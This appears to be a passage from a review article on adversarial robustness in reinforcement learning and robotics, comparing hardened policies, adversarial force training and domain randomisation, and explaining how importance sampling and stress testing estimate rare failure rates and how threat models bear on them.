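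Korkmaz makes a stronger claim in a 2024 follow-up, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that hardened policies are neither safe nor robust. But the paper mainly restates the earlier experiments, so it isn't an independent confirmation. The restated results include attacks computed on an ordinary policy for one game and applied to a hardened policy for another. Their impact was 0.546 in RoadRunner, 0.659 in Pong and 0.241 in BankHeist, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for random noise.

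### Fine detail and broad changes

Korkmaz's explanation relies on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the screen (low frequency) to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel (high frequency). For the game Riverraid, Korkmaz computed how much each image change adds to or removes from each frequency band. The crafted attack added high-frequency detail, compression removed it, and the brightness and perspective changes reduced the low frequencies. On this account, a policy that has learned to resist disturbances in one band may become more sensitive to those in another. In the follow-up, attacks computed on hardened policies were concentrated in lower frequencies, which fits this explanation.

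The explanation fits the brightness results well but doesn't account for all the results in the table. Blur and compression both remove fine detail, yet in BankHeist SA-DDQN withstood blur and collapsed under compression. RADIAL, trained against the same kind of perturbation as SA-DDQN, collapsed under both. The $L_\infty$ budget also permits low-frequency changes, such as brightening every pixel by one level, so it isn't obvious why training would fail to cover them. A direct test would be to train policies against perturbations confined to one frequency band and measure how well they resist changes in the others.

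### A robot that follows its operator

Hardening can also reduce performance when nothing is disturbing the policy. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured this loss in two networks used on a real four-wheeled robot. One recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. The other uses 541 laser distance readings to choose among seven movements, so that the robot follows its operator at a distance of about one metre. Both networks learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

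The researchers trained the gesture network against the fast gradient sign method and tested it in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask.

| Training budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | – | 2 |
| 1 grey level | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 grey levels | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

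Training on attacked images made the network in the last row perform much worse without making it robust. It recognised only 32.5 per cent of those images, whereas always answering "idle" would have scored about 45 per cent. The researchers retrained only the last few layers of a large network, which may have left it unable to learn both tasks. The 18 errors are therefore evidence that this training failed, and they don't show how a successfully hardened network would perform.

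The laser network gives a cleaner test because its training guaranteed that it would follow a rule: never choose a forward movement when something is within 20 cm. Lechner and colleagues proved that it complied using interval bounds. They defined three increasingly strict versions of the rule. For example, the first applies only if three neighbouring beams detect the object, and the second applies if one does.

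| Rule | Accuracy on clean data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attack could make the network without the rule drive the robot forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The three networks with the rule were immune to this but did the robot's task worse. At level 1, the robot failed to get around some boxes and down a narrow hallway. Lechner and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the average error outside the protected situations is at least as large as the average error inside them. They expect the extra errors to occur near the boundary of those situations, and at levels 1 and 2 the robot did fail only while moving forward.

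### Autumn roads and larger networks

The same group later tested whether newer training methods reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*). They trained 456 models for three tasks, trying larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings and adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training.

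The driving task comes closest to testing the hypothesis. Lechner and colleagues trained networks to steer using a human driver's summer and winter recordings, with adversarial perturbation budgets from 0 to 8 grey levels. They then ran each network 400 times in a simulator built from real recordings, 100 times each in summer, winter, autumn and at night, and counted how often the car left the road. Most of the networks trained without perturbations completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. No network trained with the larger budgets drove safely, even in those familiar seasons. Adversarial training also made every architecture worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn.

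Autumn leaves change large parts of the picture by many grey levels, so one would expect this result if training on small perturbations doesn't protect against larger ones. The networks had also become worse at driving in general, which could explain some of the autumn crashes.

In the gesture task, hardening reduced accuracy much less than the paper's summary suggests. The table shows accuracy on new images collected to resemble real use, and accuracy under an eight-level attack on images from the original recordings.

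| Network | Training budget | New images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | None | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | 4 grey levels | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer | None | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | None | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, with weight perturbation | 8 grey levels | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last network was 5 percentage points less accurate on new images than the best ordinary network, but 89 points more accurate under attack. It was slightly more accurate on new images than its own ordinary version, though the difference is within the variation between training runs.

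These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which states that the loss of accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". The introduction instead states that the loss is ten times as large as the improvement that newer methods bring over older ones. That version roughly fits the laser task, where larger networks gained a few points and the strictest rule led to a loss of about 30. It doesn't fit the gesture task, where weight perturbation with the eight-level budget raised the large transformer's accuracy on new images from 47 to 89 per cent.

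Comparing the accuracy gained and lost doesn't show whether hardening is worthwhile. A robot that nobody attacks gets no benefit from an 89-point gain in accuracy under attack, and even a 5-point loss in ordinary accuracy would make it worse. Lechner and colleagues' stronger argument is that ordinary training gave the best driving across the four conditions combined.

### Adversaries that push

The results are better when the adversary disturbs a robot's body and not its view. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as RARL, in which a second policy learns to apply destabilising forces while the first learns to do its task:

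$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action of the policy $\pi$, and $f_t$ is the force chosen by the adversary $\nu$. Because the force moves the robot, the policy is trained to recover from bad positions as well as to ignore bad observations.

Forces can imitate other physical changes. A motor that pushes a cart of mass $m$ with force $F$ gives it an acceleration of $F/m$. If the real cart is 25 per cent heavier than the simulated one, the same push gives it an acceleration of $F/(1.25m) = 0.8F/m$. An adversary could produce the same effect on the lighter cart by pushing back with a force of $0.2F$. If the adversary's budget allows that force, the original argument about milder disturbances also applies to the heavier load.

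*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that policies trained only against forces also coped better when the robot's mass differed from its mass in training, most clearly in a task that involves balancing two linked poles. According to the paper, RARL similarly helps policies cope with changed physical parameters.

RARL is difficult to train because the adversary often learns faster than the policy. If the adversary knocks the robot over at every attempt, the policy learns little about walking. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the adversary's reward that discourages it from attacking a robot that is already close to falling. In the same paper, strengthening the attack at such moments made training severely unstable.

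They tested the trained policies without an adversary, in simulations with altered masses, friction and joint damping. Their method had the highest average return on all four tasks, ahead of RARL, three of RARL's successors and an ordinary SAC policy. Its advantage on the hopping task is uncertain because results varied greatly between training runs.

### A humanoid on stairs and gravel

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test on a real robot. It compares adversarial training with domain randomisation. Domain randomisation, the standard way to prepare a simulated policy for reality, varies physical parameters and sensor noise at random during training. Both methods could make equally large changes to the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its chosen movements, and the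 strength and stiffness of its joints.

The adversary also chose when to attack and received a penalty for each step on which it attacked. It learned to attack when the robot was about to climb a stair and not while it was on flat ground. Training alternated between the adversary and the policy, which could already walk at the start.

Zhang and colleagues then ran both policies on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, 20 times on each kind of ground.

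| Ground | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 trials with adversarial training and 64 with domain randomisation. With only 20 trials per row, the gains on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, but the overall difference is too large to be. The second task was a 48-second dance. The policy trained with randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds, and the adversarially trained one finished. Part of the advantage could come from extra rounds of training if the comparison policy didn't receive as many.

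In simulation, the researchers also tested each policy against both kinds of disturbance.

| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

As the hypothesis predicts, training the policy against the worst disturbance also protected it from random disturbances of the same kind, but training it on random disturbances did not protect it from the worst one.

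It was important that the adversary attacked only some of the time. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that attacked at every step, the policies became overcautious. As they made the attacks stronger, the policies' performance without disturbances fell below that of policies trained with domain randomisation. Penalising the adversary too heavily for attacking also hurt training, because it then attacked too rarely for the policy to learn from it.

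### Random faults and worst-case faults

Domain randomisation is a demanding baseline because it has worked on many real machines. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an object detector that learned only from randomised synthetic images and located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. It also describes a drone and a robot hand trained in randomised simulators. For a four-legged robot, however, it reports that randomising the physics was not enough until researchers had built a better model of the motors.

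*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) shows that results from an undisturbed simulation can be misleading. In simulation, a policy trained without randomisation was only slightly slower than the other policies and survived about as often. Policies of this kind made the real bicycle vibrate strongly and fall over immediately.

In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found that training with random faults gave the best results. They simulated faulty motors by strengthening or weakening each joint command by up to 30 per cent (50 per cent for the four-legged Ant), and kept the fault the same throughout an episode. Each policy first learned from recorded data, then continued training with no faults, random faults, or faults that a search procedure had selected to do the most harm.

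| Robot | Faults in the test | Trained without faults | Trained with random faults | Trained with worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper | Worst-case | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst-case | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Random | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant | Worst-case | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

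When tested against random faults, only Hopper clearly benefited from training on the worst faults. That training made no difference to HalfCheetah and left Ant slightly worse off than training without faults. Training on random faults gave the best result against random faults on all three robots, and also the best result with no faults.

This is consistent with the inequality at the start of this section, which guarantees that a policy will do at least as well under a random fault as under the worst one. The worst-case-trained policies did. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that they will do better than a policy trained on random faults, which can be weak against rare combinations and still do well on average.

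Adversarial training may have done better on the humanoid for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues' adversary kept adapting to the policy and chose when to attack, whereas Ayabe and colleagues selected their faults in advance, against the policy as it was before the extra training. Second, Ayabe and colleagues drew their random test faults from the same distribution as the random training faults, which favours the policy trained on random faults. Zhang and colleagues tested on real stairs and gravel, which neither of their training methods matched exactly.

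Both approaches depend on someone choosing a suitable range of disturbances. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that a fixed range is not enough when a robot's dynamics change greatly, and uses recordings from a real two-legged robot to adapt the policy beyond that range.

### Games with the difficulty removed

Some ordinary changes alter the game itself rather than physically disturbing the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edited the memory of running Atari games, mostly to make the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. They also made changes that players may not notice, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

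Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with DQN, PPO and several other methods on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. Agents trained with IMPALA, which used a more complex network, still scored above human level on average. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels lost the least, about 20 per cent. The researchers also had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a simplified version. They report that people adapted to the simplified games far better than the agents did.

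In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. Agents learn to use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, a change that should not affect a competent player, the agents played worse.

Training against small pixel changes gives an agent no reason to abandon this shortcut. An adversary that can change each pixel by only one grey level can't hide or move a paddle, so the paddle remains as reliable a guide to the ball as before. Blüml and colleagues didn't test hardened agents, but an experiment with a cooking game did.

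In Overcooked, two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* altered the starting kitchen by placing up to three extra items on counters or in pots. The scores are averages over six kitchens.

| Training | Usual kitchen | Randomly altered | Altered by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
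| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |

RADIAL did better than ordinary training in four of the six randomly altered kitchens, so resistance to small perturbations helped somewhat here. But it lost 20 to 45 per cent of its score in the usual kitchens, and training on varied kitchens worked three times as well under random alterations without a comparable loss. Half of the altered starting kitchens in that training were random and half came from the attacker, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of adversarial selection.

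In these experiments, how well the training disturbances could imitate the later ones mattered more than whether an adversary had chosen them. Forces and altered joint strengths can reproduce much of what a heavy load, a worn motor or a loose stone does to a robot, and policies hardened this way kept their advantage in changed simulations and, for the humanoid, on real ground. Hardening against pixel changes of one grey level, which can't imitate autumn leaves, a tilted camera or an onion on the counter, had mixed results. Under blur in BankHeist it protected SA-DDQN almost completely but did nothing for RADIAL, and a moderate increase in brightness ruined a hardened policy while barely affecting an ordinary one. The evidence for this difference between forces and pixels comes from different tasks and training methods. None of these studies compared hardening against pixel changes, hardening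 against forces and plain randomisation for a camera-based reinforcement-learning policy on a real robot, under the same changes of light and ground.

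## Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a policy has three separate questions about its failures: whether a failure exists, how often it will occur in operation, and whether someone could cause it on purpose. A successful attack on its own shows only that a failure exists.

| Question | What answers it | What a successful attack adds |
|---|---|---|
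| Does a failure exist? | One reproducible example | The example |
| How often will it occur in operation? | Tests drawn from operating conditions, or weighted to match them | Nothing on its own |
| Could someone cause it on purpose? | An attack that uses only the access and tools a real attacker would have | An answer, if the threat model is realistic |

How often a failure occurs can depend heavily on the opponent. KataGo rarely builds the rings that the cyclic attack captures, so this failure is rare in its ordinary games, but a person who has learned the attack can cause it in most games.

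### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy fails on average once in 10,000 episodes. A tester who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$). With 10,000 tests, the chance is still 37 per cent.

A clean record still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

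$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. The upper limit is much higher for small experiments. In the stop-sign simulations described earlier, the car stopped in all ten trials of each attack at each speed, but ten clean trials are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26 per cent (by the exact formula, since $3/n$ is a poor approximation for small $n$).

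Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 test episodes without a failure. A policy that fails just under once in 10,000 episodes would almost certainly fail at least once in that many tests. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing them all, a policy would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. The tests must also be independent and come from the conditions the policy will meet, since thousands of drives on one sunny road provide little evidence about driving in fog.

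### From a search to a rate

An attack may find a failure within a few dozen attempts, but that number depends on how good the search is, not on how often the failure would occur without an attack. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and connects the last with certification.

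Importance sampling can turn the results of a search into a rate. The tester draws situations $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that favours failures, then corrects for having favoured them:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in operation, $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is called the weight. If a situation is 500 times as common in the tests as in operation, each failure there has a weight of 1/500.

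Suppose a delivery robot never falls on a dry floor and falls in 10 per cent of its runs on a wet one. Floors are wet in 0.1 per cent of real runs, so it falls once in 10,000 runs on average. The tester wets the floor in half of 1,000 test runs and sees about 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002 / 1000 = 0.0001$, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. Random testing would need more than 500,000 runs to reach the same precision.

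The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. Nobody knows that distribution before testing, so a practical method has to approach it in stages. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which studies errors in language models, starts from a rough distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the failures found so far.

### Missed failures and unknown conditions

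The correction works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever the policy can fail in operation. Suppose the robot also meets a glass door in 0.05 per cent of runs and walks into it half the time, which adds 2.5 failures per 10,000 runs. If the tests contain no glass doors, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 3.5 in 10,000, and the standard error does not account for this difference.

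Including glass doors in very few tests hardly helps. If one test in 100,000 has a glass door, that test's weight is $0.0005/0.00001 = 50$. A series of 1,000 tests has about a 99 per cent chance of containing no glass door and giving an estimate that is too low. If it does contain one and the robot hits it, that single failure adds 5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is right on average over many such series, but the estimate from almost any one series is badly wrong.

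Search methods are prone to this error because they tend to return to whatever worked before. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods for finding individual failures often converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. A numerical example in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) has only two variables and three failure regions, yet a sampler can easily miss the third region and give a biased estimate.

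As a precaution, "Measuring Five-Nines Reliability" draws some of its tests from the ordinary distribution $p$. If half of them come from $p$, no weight can exceed 2, so a single failure can't distort the result. But these tests are unlikely to find the missing failures. In 500 ordinary runs, the delivery robot has only about a 12 per cent chance of hitting a glass door even once.

Even with a perfect search, the tester would still need to know $p$. If floors are wet in 1 per cent of real runs and the tester assumed 0.1 per cent, the robot falls ten times as often as the tester calculated. The test results would not reveal the error, because the tester chose how often to wet the floor.

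### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind applied importance sampling to reinforcement-learning agents controlling a simulated humanoid and a simulated racing car. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples of failure, so they used its more frequent failures from earlier in training to train a network that predicts which starting conditions are dangerous. They then concentrated their tests on those conditions and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

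Estimating the failure rate took about 750 tests for one agent, compared with 11,000 random tests (a factor of about 15), and 15,000 compared with 510,000 for the other (a factor of 34). DeepMind (2019) reports that just finding a failure with this kind of search can take minutes, while random testing would take days or miss the failure entirely.

The method relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors. That is plausible for a humanoid that has always struggled with one awkward starting pose, but less plausible for a weakness that appears only with skill. A beginner at Pong has not yet learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball, so its record can't show how a skilled agent will play when that guide fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how well the predictor covers the agent's failures.

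### Adaptive stress testing

Another line of work looks for the likeliest failure. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, much as the SA-RL attacker does. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t\,|\,s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

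where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the system was from failing, and $p(x_t\,|\,s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that cause a failure the algorithm prefers the most probable one. SA-RL has no such preference, and any disturbance within its budget is as good as any other.

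Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic and searched each for pilot manoeuvres that would bring the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found such manoeuvres in 18 encounters, while random simulation given the same computing time found none.

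The 18 per cent is the search's success rate. In nearly six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of the search's rate. Lee and colleagues also judged many of the failures to be extremely unlikely in practice. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass.

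The failure rate is the total probability of all sequences that end in failure, but adaptive stress testing looks only for the most likely one. That sequence's probability can be far lower than the failure rate. For example, any particular sequence of 50 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in $10^{15}$, yet getting between 20 and 30 heads is common because a vast number of sequences produce it.

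The search is good at finding problems that engineers can fix. When Lee and colleagues simulated three aircraft at once, they found cases in which all three received conflicting instructions and were told to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this rare flaw and were working on it.

### A truck that passed 2,000 tests

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner uses rules and optimisation rather than a learned policy. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

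| Test method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The diffusion-based search repeatedly trains a generative model on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but its collisions were more varied and the noise involved was much more likely to occur. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck couldn't have braked hard enough.

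The 2,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate below about 0.15 per cent for this manoeuvre and noise model, by the $3/n$ rule. The two searches show that the rate isn't zero. Warner and colleagues didn't estimate a rate from their results, and the noise model would make any such estimate hard to trust.

They present the model as an upper bound on the errors of any sensor that meets its specification. But the model treats the error at each moment as independent of the last, and they found that a collision required a sustained error to the left. If errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row exceed one standard deviation to the left is about 1 in 100 million, but it rises to 16 per cent if a badly aligned sensor repeats the same error throughout the manoeuvre. A specification that limits only the size of errors would allow both kinds of error.

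### Rates for learned policies

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which situations would make a learned robot policy fail. They used it to collect more training data from those situations, and on two of their five sets of tasks they used importance sampling to estimate how often the policy failed. A PPO policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs before the extra training and 1.5 times after it. Measuring the first rate to within about 10 per cent without importance sampling would take roughly 280,000 runs.

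Long episodes make the weights very uneven, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If a test makes each of 20 pushes twice as likely as in operation, a run with all 20 has a weight of $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate. A common way to measure the damage is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

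where $w_i$ is the weight of run $i$. If one of ten runs has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the ten are worth about 3.3 ordinary runs.

In He and colleagues' test, a real robot arm had to pick up a banana and put it down elsewhere. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2 to 3.7 per cent, but the effective sample size of the 50 trials was only 12.4. Even 12 ordinary trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 22 per cent. He and colleagues describe the estimates as imprecise, and the improvement on the real arm remains uncertain.

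Checking an estimate of how often a very rare failure occurs requires a reference value. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) had independent reference probabilities for more than 300 rare events in the outputs of two language models, some as rare as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The randomness in these outputs comes from the model's own choices, whose probabilities the tester can compute exactly, but someone testing a robot cannot do this for the probability of a wet floor.

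*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible situations when the tester has no idea where an almost flawless policy might fail and the most difficult tasks reveal nothing. The tester is then less likely to miss a whole region, but the share of tests that fail is again not the policy's failure rate in operation.

### Would anyone attack this way?

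A failure that almost never occurs by chance may still matter if someone can cause it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a threat model needs a plausible attacker, and that attackers often have easier options than making an imperceptible change. Someone who wants self-driving cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over. Neither requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

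"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need a change that people couldn't distinguish from the original. Subtlety can help an attacker avoid blame or repeat the attack for longer, but an attacker who can't be subtle can usually use a more obvious attack instead.

They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and waits for a mistake. Many defences against small perturbations make this attack easier because they increase the number of mistakes on ordinary inputs. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and may be able to repeat it by recreating the conditions.

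The evidence on driving largely supports them. Most of the printed stickers failed to hide signs from commercial cars, and covering a sign with a bag would have been cheaper. Their argument is weaker against attacks that have no simple substitute. For example, a player can't beat KataGo by disrupting the game, and the cyclic attack uses only legal moves. The argument also doesn't apply to visible patches and altered objects, because those attacks don't depend on being imperceptible.

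Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion that a model which errs on a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. He argued that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The inputs produced by the fast gradient sign method occupy no volume, but an attacker can generate them on demand.

How much robustness is worth then depends on how often an attacker is present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened image classifier was the better choice only if attacks of the specified kind made up at least 7.1 per cent of cases. The same calculation works for the gesture-recognition networks described earlier. If a fraction $a$ of inputs are attacked, the best ordinary network and the hardened large transformer have the same overall accuracy when

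$$94.1(1-a) + 0.8a = 88.9(1-a) + 89.7a$$

which gives $a \approx 5.5$ per cent. Few robots will face attacks on one input in 18, though a mistake that an attacker chooses may do more harm than a random one.

### Reasons to test the worst case anyway

One reply is that average performance fails to capture how a model behaves on its worst inputs, as Uesato and other co-authors had argued earlier in 2018 in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The strongest support for this reply comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which responds directly to Gilmer and colleagues. Its adversary chooses among starting conditions that the agent could really meet, so the failures it finds matter even if nobody attacks the agent.

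The reply is much less convincing for tiny changes to pixels. In the earlier made-up Pong example, random noise would have to shift the gap between the two Q-values by about 119 times the typical amount to change the paddle's move. The probability of such a shift is below 1 in $10^{3000}$. The attack proves that the policy has a flaw, but such noise will never trigger it. Korkmaz's rotated and brightened screens are better evidence of a practical problem, since a badly mounted camera could produce something similar.

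Attackers also adapt, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use stops applying once somebody looks for the failure. Gilmer and colleagues cite 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, and every defence of KataGo lost to a retrained attacker. This is a good reason to test a defence with attacks designed for it, but not to restrict those attacks to small perturbations, because an attacker who adapts can use the bag instead.

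A more speculative reply is that capable systems may meet optimised inputs even without a human attacker. Gilmer and colleagues don't make this argument, but they describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. The optimiser could be another program, such as a planner that picks the plan a learned network scores highest. The more plans it compares, the larger the error in the winning score tends to be. If 1,000 plans are in fact equally good and the network's errors follow a bell curve, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.5 for ten plans.

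The simulated blockers that won by lying on the ground show that an opponent trained only to win can find such errors in another policy. But those blockers practised for millions of steps against a victim that never changed. Two delivery robots that occasionally pass each other, each trained for its own task, would have far less opportunity to learn how to make the other fail, and no reward for doing so. Programs that trade in the same market all day are more like the blockers in the experiment, because each can learn from the others' reactions and profit from their mistakes.
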